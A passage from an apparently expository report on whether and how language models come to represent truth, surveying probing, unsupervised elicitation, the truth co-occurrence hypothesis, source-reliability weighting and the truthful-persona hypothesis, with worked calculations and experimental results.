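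Farquhar and colleagues also argue that a model would have many truth-like features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps it predict internet text. The list of misconceptions takes 286 bits and shortens the code for twenty authors' answers by about 2,500 bits, so a separate list for each large community would also shorten the total description, which supports their argument. The probe for a past era's beliefs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* is some evidence that models represent the beliefs of particular groups.

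A stricter consistency test could rule out some versions of majority belief. Suppose a third of authors accept two claims, a third accept only the first and a third accept only the second. Each claim has a two-thirds majority, but only a third of authors accept both, so a probe for majority belief would call each claim true and their conjunction false. But a consistent fiction or a consistent false theory would still pass the test. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of truth in some other possible world, which obeys logic as strictly as truth in this one. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter can always find a way to look consistent without being honest, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

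### Stronger searches and harder tests

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of a probe to label every claim in a set true or false. Their method scores the labels by how well the pretrained model predicts each one from all the others, minus a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same question true. It starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score. A high score means that the labels follow a single concept the model already has.

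On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, labels found this way worked about as well as the correct labels for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and moderately worse for the 8-billion version. This counts somewhat against the objection, because labels that followed popular opinion would presumably also form a single concept, yet the search found the correct labels. But many web articles debunk famous misconceptions, so the search may have found what a careful debunker would say. TruthfulQA had also been public for years when Meta trained Llama 3, so the training text may include the answers.

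Another experiment is harder to explain as a simulation of human opinion. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the method identified the man's post with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human judges. A model that only reproduced what people would guess should have scored closer to 60%. But the method did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun.

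Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when some other concept is more prominent than truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and marked one at random. In some prompts the mark was a character agreeing with the solution, and in others it was extra punctuation or a different tense. The more prominent the mark, the more it drew the elicitation methods away from the correct solution. On a set of political claims with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted the claims by leaning even when prompted for accuracy.

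CCS, PCA and a prompting method in which the model learns from its own earlier labels all had trouble with at least some of these tests. So did a probe trained on correctly labelled number comparisons. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several probes, and adding easy labelled examples to hard unlabelled ones, but neither fully solved the problem. They ran the tests with competing features only on a small model, and a larger one may represent truth more prominently.

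The compression argument suggests a reason political leaning would be more prominent than accuracy, although Canavan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. An author's politics affects word choice throughout a page, so representing it saves bits on many tokens. Representing the accuracy of a single claim saves bits only if that accuracy affects what the author is likely to write next.

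## How true statements appearing together give truth predictive value

In the example of the twenty authors, a record of which statements were false didn't help prediction, because an author who got one question wrong was no more likely to get the next one wrong. Ravfogel and colleagues instead propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that in natural text true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. For example, an author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. If the hypothesis is right, a model that works out whether a passage has been accurate so far can better predict the rest of it.

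The hypothesis adds one latent variable to the table of facts, a true/false bit for the whole passage. The table gives the right answer to a question, and the bit indicates whether the passage's author is likely to give that answer.

### What the hidden bit saves

Ravfogel and colleagues calculate the saving for an artificial language in which every sequence has four tokens, x, y, x', y'. The tokens x and x' are subjects, and y and y' are the answers the text gives for them, as in "France, Paris, Germany, Berlin". Let g(x) be the right answer for x, and let A be the number of possible answers. Each sequence has a hidden bit T, which equals 1 with probability ρ. If T is 1, both answers are right; otherwise, both are picked at random from the A possibilities.

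Suppose a model has memorised every right answer and must predict y'. If it also has T, its loss is zero when T is 1, because y' is certain to be g(x'). When T is 0, all A answers are equally likely, and the loss is log₂ A bits. The average loss is (1−ρ) log₂ A bits.

A model without T has to cover both cases at once. When A is large, its best prediction gives g(x') a probability of about ρ and every other answer a probability of (1−ρ)/A. A right answer then costs −log₂ ρ bits and a random one costs log₂ A − log₂(1−ρ) bits, for an average of

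−ρ log₂ ρ + (1−ρ)[log₂ A − log₂(1−ρ)]

Subtracting the cost with T removes the log₂ A terms and leaves

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1−ρ) log₂(1−ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the average number of bits it takes to specify T.

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Saving on y', in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0 |

When ρ is high, most of the reduction in loss from having T comes from the rare false sequences. At ρ = 0.99, a model without T uses 0.014 more bits than necessary on a true sequence and 6.6 more on a false one. Only one sequence in a hundred is false, but these sequences account for about four fifths of the total excess. T therefore helps mainly by lowering the probability the model gives to right answers after it has seen a wrong one.

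The model isn't given T and has to infer it from y, which is easy when there are many possible answers. If there are 512, a random answer is correct only once in 512 times, so after "France, Paris" T is almost certainly 1. The sequences contain none of the stylistic clues that the truthful-persona argument relies on, so the model can infer T only by comparing y with what it has memorised.

### How one layer checks a fact

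Ravfogel and colleagues show how a very small network can carry out this check. Its single attention layer adds to each token's vector an average of contributions from that token and the ones before it. A normalisation step then divides the vector by its length. Large language models have similar steps in every layer.

To make the mechanism visible, each token has its own coordinate in the vectors. A separate set of coordinates holds the predictions, and a larger number there makes a token more likely to come next. Write in(France) for the coordinate that identifies France and out(Paris) for the one that predicts Paris. After training, and with all strengths set to 1 for simplicity, the layer adds the following contributions:

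- for the token France: −in(France) + out(Paris)
- for the token Paris: +in(France) − out(Paris)
- for the token Rome: +in(Italy) − out(Rome)

France's contribution contains the stored fact that its capital is Paris. When the text reads "France, Paris", the two contributions cancel completely. When it reads "France, Rome", they add up to −in(France) + out(Paris) + in(Italy) − out(Rome), a vector of length 2. In the trained network, the strengths of these terms aren't all equal, so the contributions of a matching pair may cancel only partly. The squared length of their sum is still smaller than for a mismatched pair, by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where the α's are the strengths of the "in" terms and the β's are those of the "out" terms, all positive.

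A linear probe cannot yet detect a difference in length. The vectors for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris" have the same sum as the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome". A linear probe's scores add up in the same way, so the two false pairs have the same total score as the two true pairs. No threshold can therefore have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

Normalisation solves the problem. The vector at the answer token also contains that token's own coordinate and a marker for its position, each with a value of 1. Averaging over two tokens halves the contributions listed above. With all strengths equal to 1, the vector has a length of √2 for a match and √3 for a mismatch. Normalisation divides the position marker by this length, so the marker becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for a match and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for a mismatch. A probe that reads only this coordinate can therefore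 separate true from false.

The same difference in length changes the prediction at the next token. After "France, Paris, Germany", only Berlin has a positive prediction coordinate. After "France, Rome, Germany", the coordinate for Paris is as high as the one for Berlin, and normalisation shrinks both because the vector is longer. The network is therefore more confident in Berlin after a true statement than after a false one. Ideally, it would give every answer the same probability after a false statement, but it doesn't.

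### Memorising first, checking later

The network in this analysis has fixed attention and a separate coordinate for each token. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained versions that learned all their parameters, with 512 subjects, 512 answers and ρ = 0.99. The one-layer network memorised the answers within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, by which point it gave the memorised answer a probability of almost 1, even in false sequences. A probe began to separate true sequences from false ones only at around 7,500 batches, or about a million sequences. The probability of the memorised answer in false sequences fell at about the same time.

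The order makes sense, because the network can't check an answer against a fact it hasn't stored. Memorising the facts reduces the bits needed to encode an answer from 9 to about 0.17, while inferring T removes only about 0.08 bits more.

In most three-layer runs, the network's first layer checked at y whether the fact was true, and its second layer copied the result to x'. The truth signal appeared later when ρ was higher, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It never appeared at ρ = 1, where every sequence is true and representing truth can't improve prediction.

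The simpler network with fixed attention developed the truth direction even at ρ = 1, and applied it correctly to false sequences, which were absent from its training data. Since the saving is zero at ρ = 1, the direction in that network is a by-product of how a network with normalisation stores facts. A network that can choose where to attend learns at ρ = 1 to attend only to the current token, which removes the comparison. Clustered falsehoods therefore matter most for the more flexible network, because they make the comparison useful for prediction and so training preserves it.

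Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment in English with CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work and what languages they speak. They made a false version of each fact by swapping in another answer of the same kind, such as a different employer. Then they joined random statements into pairs in which both were true or both were false, and trained small transformers with a more standard design on these pairs. The networks again memorised first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was nearly perfect.

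Each of these networks saw only one type of fact, such as employers. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why truth directions in large models transfer between types of fact, so that a probe trained on number comparisons also works on Spanish translations. The toy mechanism gives some reason to expect such transfer, because the position marker is the same coordinate whatever the fact is about. But Ravfogel and colleagues left generalisation between types of fact to future work.

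### Pretrained models

If large models have learned that false statements tend to appear together, a few false sentences should lower the probability they assign to facts they have memorised. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with CounterFact statements about the languages people speak. They placed either true or false sentences before a statement and measured the probability the model assigned to the correct language. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones, so encoding the correct answer would take about 2.2 more bits.

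They then tested whether a truth direction contributes to this. A probe separated true statements from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. At layer 11, they added three times the difference between the average true and false vectors to the activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences, partly offsetting their effect.

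The hypothesis predicts both results, but they could have other explanations. Language models continue many kinds of pattern in a prompt, so a model might continue a list of people paired with the wrong languages without having learned anything about how falsehoods are distributed in its training text. The steering test compares the steered model only with the unsteered one, without a control such as Marks and Tegmark's direction derived from merely likely text.

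Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether the two phases occur on ordinary web text using Pythia-6.9B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training. They gave each copy a CounterFact statement preceded by statements that were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could tell the two kinds of context apart, and how much less certain the prediction was after false context than after true context, measured by entropy.

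| Training step | Correct completions | Extra entropy after false context | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, the truth signal grows with the number of memorised facts, whereas in the toy network it appears long after memorisation. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because Pythia keeps meeting new facts during training, while the toy network sees the same ones repeatedly. A bigger difference is that they found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy network shows that clustered falsehoods can produce a truth direction, but large models probably compute theirs in some other way. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism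 as one possibility among several.

### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The direct evidence that the hypothesis holds in natural text is a single statistic from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels 112,276 mentions of events according to whether the event happened. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 2,913 training documents and kept the 71,274 mentions whose labels express certainty. About 2.1% of these were labeled "certain-false". If such mentions were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same document would be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, and a statistical test showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that false assertions tend to cluster in the same articles.

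But Li and colleagues give the label "certain-false" to an event that, according to the text, certainly did not happen or will not happen, so the label doesn't appear to mark false assertions. In one of their examples, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" is certain-false, yet the sentence may be true. The scheme comes from an earlier dataset, FactBank, and Saurí's *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (2008) gives similar examples. In "The size of the contingent was not disclosed", the disclosure is the event that did not happen.

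Li and colleagues also told annotators to use only the text provided, and Saurí tells annotators to treat all sources as equally reliable. An army's victory is therefore labeled certain-true in an article that wrongly reports it, and certain-false in an article that correctly reports that the army did not win. So the statistic seems to measure a tendency for articles that mention one event that did not happen to mention others. An article about a cancelled tournament would do this without containing a false statement.

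Some of the clustering may come from the annotation rules. Under one rule that Li and colleagues list, if an event certainly did not happen, its preconditions are also labeled certain-false, so one such label can produce others in the same document.

The choice of text is also a problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but they come from *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection drawn from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors try to remove false claims, so it is a poor place to look for pages full of them.

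Even taken at face value, the statistic implies a small saving. One certain-false mention raises the chance that another mention in the same document is certain-false from about 2.1% to 4.3%. By the same kind of calculation as before, this saves roughly 0.0003 bits on the later statement. If all the statements in a document shared one truth value, as in the toy data, the saving at the same error rate would be about 0.15 bits, or 500 times as much. The real saving could exceed 0.0003 bits if a model combined evidence from many statements, or on conspiracy sites, where falsehoods may cluster more strongly than on Wikipedia.

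The hypothesis could still be true. Conspiracy sites and parody pages exist, and errors are probably not spread evenly over the internet. Measuring this properly would require checking the individual statements on many web pages against outside evidence.

### Truth as the most frequent answer

The toy data are built so that the "true" answer for a subject is the one the training text gives most often, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, and this choice matters for both arguments in this report. They also describe the truth that pretrained models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data.

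Random corruption ensures that the right answer is always the most frequent one. Even if only 10% of the sequences were true, the right answer out of 512 possibilities would appear in about 10% of the text on a subject, and each wrong one in less than 0.2%. But real errors are often shared, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that false versions of real claims have a distribution of their own. If everyone who got a subject wrong gave the same false answer, a network could memorise both sets of answers, and T would only indicate which set a passage uses.

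If most text repeats a misconception, such as the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a network like the toy one would store it as the answer. The network would then treat a page that denies the myth as inaccurate and become less confident in everything else on the page. If the page is accurate on other subjects, this raises the loss, so training should eventually stop the network from treating the denial as a sign of error.

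Training may still not lead the network to mark the myth as false. Doing so would lower the loss only if pages that repeat the myth were less accurate on other subjects than pages that reject it. Many people who believe the myth are right about nearly everything else, so its presence on a page does little to help predict the rest. A claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more useful for prediction because it probably appears alongside other false claims. Truth co-occurrence therefore helps a model learn to separate true from false when a false statement is a sign of an unreliable source, but helps much less when reliable and unreliable sources share the same mistake.

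## Learning which sources to rely on

A model that gave more weight to sources that are usually right could sometimes recover the truth even when most authors are wrong. Because the training text has no reliable labels for which claims are true, the model can estimate a source's reliability only from how well the source agrees with other text, though under some conditions that is enough.

### Scoring sources without an answer key

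Statisticians first solved a version of this problem for medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of the people who record a patient's details, even when nobody knows the true details. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally true.
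2. Score each source by how often it gives the provisional answer.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to sources with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. The probability that k is the true answer to a question is proportional to

π_k × θ₁ × θ₂ × … × θ_M

where π_k is the share of questions whose true answer is k, and θ_m is the estimated probability that source m would give the answer it gave if k were true. If these estimates are correct, this is the best possible way to combine the answers, as the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. The method is still in use. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it to researchers who have several language models label the same items, because it beats a majority vote when the models make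 different kinds of error.

Suppose one source answers yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time, three others do so 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 95% source agrees with each of the others on 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of questions, while any two of the others agree on only 58%. The best source stands out because the others agree with it more than they agree with one another.

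| Stage | Score of the 95% source | Score of each 70% source |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| After one reweighting | 87.2% | 73.0% |
| After five reweightings | 91.3% | 71.2% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 70% |

The scores approach the true values gradually. Dawid and Skene themselves called the procedure "slow but sure".

Keeping such scores helps a text predictor. Suppose it has stored the true answers to 1,000 questions and has to encode these four sources' answers to them. If it uses one average error rate for all four, each answer takes 0.791 bits on average. With a separate error rate for each source, that falls to 0.733 bits, which saves about 230 bits over the 4,000 answers. Storing four error rates takes far less space than that. Gradient descent doesn't run Dawid and Skene's procedure, but a network can lower its loss by doing something equivalent.

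### One good source against three weaker ones

Now suppose the 95% source answers "yes" to a new question and the three 70% sources answer "no". Before seeing any answers, the predictor considers "yes" and "no" equally likely. The 95% source is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to answer "yes" when "yes" is correct as when it is wrong. Each "no" from a 70% source favours "no" by a factor of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33, and the three together favour it by 2.33³ = 12.7. The odds are therefore 19 to 12.7 for "yes", a probability of 0.60, so the weighted vote agrees with the single source rather than the majority.

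If a fourth 70% source also answered "no", the factor for "no" would rise to 29.6 and the probability of "yes" would fall to 0.39, making "no" the more likely answer.

If the three weaker sources had all copied their answer from one text, they would together provide only as much evidence as that text. The odds would be 19 to 2.33, and the probability of "yes" would be 0.89. But the predictor can get this result only if it accounts for the copying.

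### What agreement leaves undetermined

According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method's key assumption is that sources answer independently of one another once the true answer is fixed. Copying violates this assumption, and the resulting error is worse than counting one text three times. Suppose the three weaker sources copy the same text on every question. They always agree with one another, and they agree with the 95% source 68% of the time. From this pattern, the method estimates that each copy is 100% accurate and the best source is 68% accurate, so it ranks the sources in the wrong order and follows the copies on every question.

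Even without copying, the same agreement between sources fits two opposite accounts of which answers are true. If every true answer is replaced with its opposite, and every accuracy with its complement, 95% becomes 5% and 70% becomes 30%. The best source and a weaker one still agree on 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 68% of questions, and every other pattern of answers is as likely as before. It is impossible to tell from the answers alone which account is right, so one has to assume that sources are mostly better than chance. Starting from majority answers builds in this assumption. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes it explicitly by starting from scores under which most annotators label consistently. The model also fitted held-out data better from this start than from the best of 30 random ones.

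The answers can be enough to determine the scores, apart from the swap. Nobody had shown this when Dawid and Skene published their method, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs for special cases, including the one in the example, where each source has a single accuracy.

The method fails on common misconceptions, as a simple majority vote does. If 18 of 20 authors who are each right 90% of the time repeat the same myth, the method multiplies their factors as if their errors were independent and gives the myth odds of more than a quadrillion to one.

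### Learning from marked documents

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a language model rely more on some sources than others. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia and gave 4,000 famous people random aliases such as "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, which stated whom an alias stood for. Others were questions and answers about the person behind an alias, for instance that xyz was a queen.

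Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag were consistent with the questions and answers. For example, if a definition equated xyz with Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag were inconsistent with the questions and answers. One might equate abc with Socrates when, according to the answers, abc lived in the UK. The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so the model could connect them only through what it had stored in its weights.

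In a second stage of training, the model saw only definitions, for new people and new aliases. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked it questions about the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, a small difference that was consistent across 20 runs. The training loss was essentially the same for all the definitions, so the model had apparently memorised them equally well but used the reliably tagged ones more. Because the second stage contained no questions, using those definitions more did not lower the loss there. The first stage had changed how the model learned from later text, an effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning.

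The effect was stronger in larger models. Among the Pythia models, it became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This makes sense because a model can't detect that a definition of abc as Socrates is wrong unless it has learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The effect also weakened as Krasheninnikov and colleagues increased the number of documents per training step, and it nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset, though the model's answers also got worse overall.

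In another version, the tags only partly predicted whether a definition was true. When they were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, so the tag outweighed the evidence about the particular alias. When each tag was right only half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether the definition fitted the questions.

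Some of the new definitions, however, carried a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, and when they trained the model on all the data in a single stage, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag. So, on the direct question, the two-stage experiment is better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to favour the reliable one.

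It is also unclear how the model uses the tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations during a question about an alias to predict which tag the alias's definition had carried. With the standard word order, the probe did no better than chance. The tag therefore seems to have its effect during training, when the model learns the definition, and the model probably doesn't retrieve the tag later to determine whether to use the definition. A network that learns in this way to rely on some sources more than others may not contain a truth signal that a probe could find.

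In this experiment, "reliable" meant only that a tag's definitions helped to predict the questions and answers, which the experimenters chose. If they had written questions and answers full of errors, a tag whose definitions matched those errors would have counted as reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that models may come to accept true facts through implicit meta-learning. They also warn that models could come to accept conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings in the same way, because so much other text agrees with them. The experiments used only artificial data, and models far larger than Pythia 2.8B have appeared since.

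### Formal style

Style is one clue to a real document's reliability. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote biographies of each in two styles, with different birth dates, universities and employers in each style. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on both and measured which style's details were more probable under the model in short test sentences.

| Comparison | Share of test sentences where the model favoured the version in the style named first |
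|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The test sentences were plain and might resemble newspaper prose more than a novel. When Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper version over the novel's 64.8% of the time. Three other models, two of them Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, and among the Pythia models the preference grew with model size.

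Li and colleagues propose that during pretraining a model learns which features go with text that agrees with the rest of the data. They tested this with made-up newspaper names. Biographies citing newspapers in group A conflicted with biographies citing group B, and other biographies in a neutral style supported one side or the other. The model had no preference when support was equal, but its preference for A grew with the support for A, even on new people with no supporting text. The model also learned a less obvious marker, whether the volume number of a fictional periodical was above or below 1,000.

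Under the same manipulation, the preference for formal style disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed when the novels had nine supporting texts for every one the newspapers had. This resembles steps 2 and 3 of Dawid and Skene's method, which give a source more weight when it agrees with the majority. It has the same weakness, since a style would also gain weight by repeating popular errors. Li and colleagues ran the experiment by training finished models further, not during pretraining, when the preference for formal style is hypothesized to arise.

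A model needs many statements from a source to estimate its reliability directly, but most people who write on the web leave only a few. Cues such as writing style or a volume number let the model apply what it has learned from other sources to an unfamiliar author. The truthful-persona argument extends this step to whole groups of authors.

### Marking where a text comes from

Experiments in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) came closer to real pretraining by supplying each document's web address during training, and the model learned more from the same amount of text. Scrambled addresses with no readable meaning worked as well as real ones, so the addresses helped by showing which documents belong together. The paper suggests that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, which would be a form of reliability weighting. Alternatively, it may only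 organise its knowledge better, without learning which groups of documents are good.

Later results don't decide between them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model given web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to reach the benchmark scores that an ordinary model reached with 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help about as much as addresses if they are fine-grained. The advantage shrank as training went on. All three papers measured how quickly models improve, which doesn't show whether a model favours a good source when two sources conflict.

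A plain warning may do little to stop a model from accepting a false claim. *Believe It or Not* tested this by placing disclaimers at the top of training documents that asserted false claims. One disclaimer stated that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. Training on the documents still made models more likely to accept the claims, and the disclaimers weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. The implanting failed when the experimenters instead instructed the model, during training, to pretend that the claims were true. A written label therefore doesn't do what the unreliable tag did for Krasheninnikov and colleagues, since that tag, unlike the disclaimers, had a record of being wrong.

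### When sources conflict in a prompt

Recent studies have put conflicting sources in the prompt instead of the training data. They test chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about the two arguments, but they show whether a model's answer depends on how many sources support a claim or on how often the claim is repeated.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

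Repetition overturned this ranking. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table and a government agency contradicted them, every model switched to the users' version, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. When the same user supplied the table twice, which adds no evidence, the models switched again, with a shift of about 30 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government. The models were responding far more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. An instruction to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of Gemma 3 4B, combined with an instruction to consider the sources, removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition.

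Models do much worse at telling reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site had given a different figure, and recorded how far they shifted their answers. They used 132 real sites with published reliability scores. The size of the shift had a correlation of 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards correct figures but no better at judging which sites to rely on. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025.

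The models had some information about which sites were reliable. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site's reliability before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores. The shifts in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores. Some of the error therefore comes from misjudging the sites, and some from not applying those judgements.

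## The truthful-persona argument: grouping authors who tend to be right

According to the truthful-persona argument, a model sorts authors into groups and applies what it learns about some members to the others. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) sets out the hypothesis.

### Personas, authors and text

Joshi and colleagues describe the training text as the result of two random draws. A persona generates authors, and each author generates text:

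θ ~ p(θ | λ)

x ~ p(x | θ)

Here λ stands for the persona, θ for an author's beliefs and style, and x for a piece of text. In the paper's example, the BBC and The New York Times come from one persona because they share beliefs about COVID vaccines and write in a similar style. InfoWars and Before It's News, two sites that publish conspiracy theories, come from another.

The hypothesis has two parts. First, a model infers from a text which persona the author belongs to, represents that persona in its activations, and continues the text accordingly. Second, the model can do this only if the truthful authors in its training data share a persona, meaning that their texts have features in common.

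The second part matters because no author is right about everything. A health agency may write accurately about vaccines and never mention eclipses, while an astronomy magazine may write accurately about eclipses and never mention vaccines. A model could learn that each is right about its own subject without forming any general notion of accuracy. But if their pages share a sober style or some basic facts, the model can group the two together and predict that the health agency would agree with the magazine if it ever wrote about eclipses.

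Grouping authors lets a model encode their answers in fewer bits. Suppose half of all authors belong to a truthful group whose members answer any yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and the other half are right 10% of the time. The model has stored the truthful group's usual answer to each question. Before it reads anything by a new author, it should give that answer a probability of 0.5, so encoding the author's answer takes one bit. After the author gives two answers that match the truthful group's, the odds that the author belongs to it are 81 to 1. The probability that the next answer also matches rises to 0.89, and encoding that answer takes 0.50 bits on average.

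An author's style can help a model predict whether the author will be right before the author has claimed anything. If four in five truthful authors write formally and only one in five of the others do, formal prose alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that the author is truthful. The probability that the author's next answer is right is then 0.74, and encoding that answer takes 0.83 bits on average. The true/false bit for a passage saves bits in the same way, but a model can infer it only from statements it can check. If accuracy on one question were unrelated to both accuracy on the next and style, encoding the answer would still take one bit.

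Joshi and colleagues call a text truthful if it agrees with facts that most experts in the field accept. They use "untruthful" for plausible but wrong information that people have published, such as conspiracy theories, and leave aside errors that a model makes up.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question

If a model infers the author's persona from the context, it should be able to get some information from a question about whether the answer will be true. For example, "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" probably comes from a page whose answer is false, while "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" could come from a much more careful page.

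Joshi and colleagues tested this with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They gave it the TruthfulQA questions, recorded its activations while it processed each question, and let it answer. They fine-tuned an OpenAI model to grade the answers as truthful or untruthful. They then trained linear probes on the activations for half the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

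The best probe, at layer 17, predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful with a weighted F1 score of about 65%. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and the weighted score averages F1 over both classes in proportion to their size.) Probes on the instruction that precedes every question scored no better than chance, and the score rose as the model processed more of the question. Probing the end of the finished answer worked only slightly better than probing the question.

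The probe also beat guessing within five of the six largest categories of TruthfulQA, so it wasn't only detecting which topics Alpaca answers better. It worked much better on economics than on stereotypes, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign that there may be several smaller clusters of truthful authors instead of one that covers every subject.

The effect is modest. The best probe accuracy that Joshi and colleagues report is about 70%, while a probe that always predicted "untruthful" would be right about 61% of the time, since the same grader judged about 39% of Alpaca's answers truthful. It is also unclear what the probe detects. They suggest style or false presuppositions in the question, and either could reveal something about the author. But a model could also represent its own chance of answering a question correctly without inferring anything about who is writing. *When Role-playing,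 Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites work from 2025 in which probes on the question alone predicted the accuracy of a model's answers.

### Fine-tuning on true and false answers

In the second test, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, paired with either true or false answers, and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions have little to do with one another. For example, learning that blood type doesn't determine personality doesn't help a model judge whether one day's weather reflects the climate. If training on true answers to some questions makes the model more truthful on the others, the training must have changed something more general than the model's answers to particular questions.

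They also fine-tuned Alpaca on the same number of examples from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two collections of ordinary questions without popular wrong answers, to check that any gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. They used a second set of 83 misconception questions, from the BigBench benchmark, to check that the model hadn't merely learned quirks of TruthfulQA. The table gives the share of truthful answers.

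| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic grading | TruthfulQA, human grading | BigBench misconceptions, human grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

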